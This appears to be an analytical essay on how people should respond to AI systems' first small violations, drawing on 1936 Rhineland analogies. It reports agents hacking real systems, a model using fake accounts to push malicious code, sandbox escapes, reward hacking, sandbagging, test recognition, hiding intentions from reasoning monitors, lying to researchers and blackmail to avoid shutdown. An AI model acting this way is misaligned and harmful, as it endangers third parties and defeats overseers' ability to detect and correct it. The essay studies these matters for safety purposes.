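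According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. In OpenAI's case, an earlier response could have removed the agents' access and the rewards for using it. There is no sign that it would have worked by convincing the agents that OpenAI was determined to stop them.

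## How should people respond to an AI system's first small violations?

People should respond to an AI system's first small violations quickly, with modest measures prepared in advance. The most useful measures close the loophole the system used and cancel any reward it earned. The Rhineland crisis supports this advice fairly well, but it is a poor guide to punishment. Penalizing a model for the violations its overseers can see may teach it to hide them. The best-known responses of 2026 pressured developers but didn't teach the models anything.

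### Preparing small responses

Sarraut wanted a police operation in March 1936, but his generals offered him only general mobilization. A developer that can only shut a project down or carry on is in a similar position. Suppose an alert about AI agents has a 10 per cent chance of reflecting a serious problem, which would do 500 units of harm if nobody acted. A shutdown would prevent all of that harm but do 100 units of harm itself. The expected harm from carrying on is only 50 units, so the developer does better to carry on.

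Suppose the developer can also cut off the agents' internet access, which costs 5 and prevents half of the harm. That saves 25 on average, for a net gain of 20. A full shutdown is then the best choice only if the chance of a serious problem is above 38 per cent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, chose a middle course in 2026 after its tests went wrong. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

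AISI paused only its highest-risk cyber tests. As it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By the start of October, it could resume most of the paused tests. That took about two months, which is a reason to build such controls before an incident.

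Developers have four main options, and each leaves something untouched.

| Response | What it can stop | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a test or deployment | Further harm while people investigate | The model's habits and their cause |
| Narrowing permissions | One route, such as internet access | Other routes that a persistent agent may find |
| Retraining | The behaviour in situations like those in training | Possibly the same behaviour elsewhere |
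| Delaying a release | Harm from public use of the model | Use of the model inside the company |

Delaying a release would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

The main objection to small responses is that they can fail while making people feel the problem is under control. OpenAI's repairs in early July, for example, did not stop new agents from building another message board within days. The French generals had a different objection, that a small operation might grow into a war, but this hardly applies to cutting off an agent's internet access. Staff should still have a larger response ready in case a small one fails, and agree beforehand on what would trigger the larger one. If they have decided that a second message board means stopping every run, they don't have to argue about it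 while the agents are working.

### Acting while the system is weak

France's military advantage was shrinking in 1936, and the people who oversee AI systems seem to be losing an advantage too. Much of their insight into a model comes from the reasoning it writes before acting. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling what they wrote there, which made the text harder to manipulate. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. The researchers expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models get more capable.

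AISI came to a similar view in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they anticipated. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't check steps the model doesn't write down. One of the paper's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

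Overseers can respond early only if they notice violations early, and developers have not always done so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic missed it until August. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May and that outside researchers discovered the attack only months later.

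Responding early to everything would also produce many false alarms. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the review found no further case as serious as the first four. Most small violations are as minor as they look. In its safety report on a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes how an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment where it was supposed to work. Anthropic rated this as low severity. Halting all work after every such incident would be expensive, and staff would probably start to ignore the alerts.

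One difference from 1936 also weakens the case for acting early. Hitler, whom France had failed to resist in 1936, was still the opponent when he threatened Czechoslovakia in 1938, whereas retraining a weak AI model does not retrain the stronger one its developer builds next year. The early response helps with the later model only if the developer carries over the repaired scoring, the better training material or the tighter security. An early violation is therefore most valuable as a warning about the conditions that produced it, which the next model will probably share.

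### Penalties that teach concealment

Some responses to early violations can make later ones harder to see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described training a model on programming tasks. The model often wrote out its plan to cheat before cheating, and a second model could catch this by reading the reasoning. The researchers then lowered the score of any attempt whose reasoning looked suspicious. After enough of this training, the model stopped writing about its intentions but still cheated often.

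Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task it cannot solve honestly. In six, it is honest and scores 0. In two, it cheats silently and scores 1. In the other two, it writes that it will cheat and then does, and a penalty lowers its score to −1. The average score is 0, so training strengthens silent cheating, weakens open cheating and does not reinforce honest attempts.

OpenAI followed its own warning. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company put no direct pressure on the models' written reasoning, so that other people could monitor it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had asked all leading developers to consider how their decisions affect this kind of monitoring, which they considered useful but fragile.

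Developers should still act against cheating. In the example, they could use the written reasoning only to find the flaw in the scoring, then fix the scoring so that cheating earns 0 whether or not the model mentions it. However, they can fix only the flaws they find. A developer that discards every version of a model whose reasoning looks bad also selects, to some extent, for reasoning that looks good, even if it never uses the reasoning in scoring.

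### Finding out what the system can do

The French general staff counted stormtroopers as soldiers and overestimated the German force. The overseers of an AI system may instead underestimate what it can do. Unlike a bluffer, a model may benefit from looking less dangerous than it is, because developers restrict or retrain models that show dangerous abilities. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*.

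In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of a game in which one team trained some models to sandbag and another team tried to identify them using ten methods. The second team could not reliably identify them from their answers, because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. Brief further training worked better, and even one correct demonstration of a task often brought out the hidden ability. But it also improved some honest models, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. The results also do not show how often models sandbag without being trained to, though Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases.

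The objection to testing a model's full strength is that the tests themselves can do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. Anthropic's four incidents happened in similar tests, after a configuration error gave models internet access they had been told they didn't have. Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards for such tests to learn what it could do without them. UK AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. An alarm went off, and there was no damage.

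AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. This is sensible, but it makes strength harder to measure, since a model in a very secure and artificial environment has more reason to suspect it is being tested.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests?

Newer Claude models behave much better in tests. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to write that it might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one of AISI's alignment tests.

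A rough calculation suggests that at least some of the improvement is real, and not just the result of Mythos 5.2 recognizing tests. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 is no better than Mythos 5 when it thinks a situation is real, but always behaves when it recognizes a test. It would have to recognize about 92 per cent of the scenarios to bring the rate down from 39 to 3.1 per cent. The AISI figure makes that possible, but a model can consider that something might be a test without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. At that rate, recognition alone would bring 39 per cent down only to about 22. These percentages come from different tests, so the calculation cannot settle the matter.

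XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, the experts closest to the evidence, also disagree about whether newer models behaved better in reruns of the July test because of improved training or because they recognized the test. cheema complains that Anthropic measures models' awareness of being tested without estimating how much it changes their behaviour, or in which direction.

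A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence.

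AISI also tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes when told to. In the least secure one, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of all its runs, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The model seems to have become better at escaping even though it now does so less often on its own initiative. A developer that looked only at the 3.1 per cent would miss its increased ability.

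### Training that carries over

The evidence on retraining is more encouraging than the results on concealment might suggest. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on older Claude models that sometimes did serious wrong in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first tried the obvious fix, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

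Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning worked much better, reducing the rate to about 3 per cent. But the most efficient training material was a set of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, even though these did not resemble the test. With one twenty-eighth as much text, they matched the best result from test-like examples, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

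Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model directly on cases like the test can improve its score without fixing the underlying problem, which then becomes harder for developers to detect. After a first violation, developers should therefore be wary of training a model on that violation until it stops. They can teach the model more generally why the limit exists, and keep some quite different tests out of training to check whether it applies the lesson elsewhere. So far the evidence comes mostly from made-up dilemmas, and nobody knows how well such training would work on agents as persistent as those of July 2026.

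### Whom do the responses of 2026 teach?

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

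Cancelling the release was an early response, and an expensive one for a company racing its competitors. It didn't change the model's weights, so the model learned nothing from it. OpenAI's staff did learn that a bad test result can stop a launch. Later models may be safer if staff look for the causes of bad results, but if they mainly look for a version that passes, they may choose one that is better at recognizing tests.

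California aimed its response at OpenAI from the start. Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet judged these claims, and OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

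Bonta is right to target developers, because they can remember a penalty and plan around it, while agents with no memory cannot. But that also means developers can learn to conceal violations. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it kept looking, and its disclosures gave regulators more to investigate. A company that expects a lawsuit for every violation it reports may search fewer transcripts. California already accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of its known incidents. Courts and regulators can reduce this problem by punishing companies more severely for failing to look for or report incidents than for incidents they promptly disclose.

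The European Commission has moved more slowly. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. It gained these powers only on 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack.

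The EU's AI Act also exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. This disagreement gives everyone a reason to wait, as the argument over the word "flagrant" did in 1936. If the exemption does cover these cases, developers will learn that the Act is weakest during testing, when several of the worst incidents have occurred.

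### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose influencing future AI systems directly, by giving them the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They mean systems with human-level abilities and long-term goals that differ from ours. If people could switch off or retrain such a system at any time, it would have little reason to restrain itself, and people would have little reason to trust it.

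Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. To use made-up numbers, suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks, 5 if it attacks a peaceful opponent, 1 if both attack and 0 if only the other attacks. Both will attack and get 1. Now suppose contracts let them trade. Trade gives each side 1 a year for ten years, but ends if either attacks. Peace is now worth 13 to each, so neither wants to attack a peaceful opponent. Attacking is still better if the other side is about to attack, so each side still needs some trust that the other won't.

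The proposal addresses the problem that resistance hardly deters a challenger with nothing to lose. If a system stood to gain 5 but risked losing property worth 20, a one-in-five chance of resistance would be enough to stop it.

But today's agents mostly lack the features that would make this work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran for a few days and kept nothing afterwards, so the prospect of losing future income would have done little to deter them. It is also unclear who would own property when hundreds of copies of one model work together. If one copy broke a contract, the law would have to specify whether the others should lose their money too.

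For stronger systems, the danger is that wealth also gives them power. If a system could gain 20 instead of 5 by attacking, ten years of trade would no longer restrain it, and it might use its earnings to reach that position. Germany's gains in the Rhineland similarly gave it more to lose but made it harder to stop. AI systems must also be able to believe the government's promise, because a government that can grant them property rights can take those rights away when it becomes frightened.

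Salib and Goldstein's plan could also make it less clear who is responsible for harm. If an AI system can own money and pay for the damage it does, its developer may argue that the victims should sue the system instead. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the developer liable too, at least while the developer decides how the system is trained and what the system can access.
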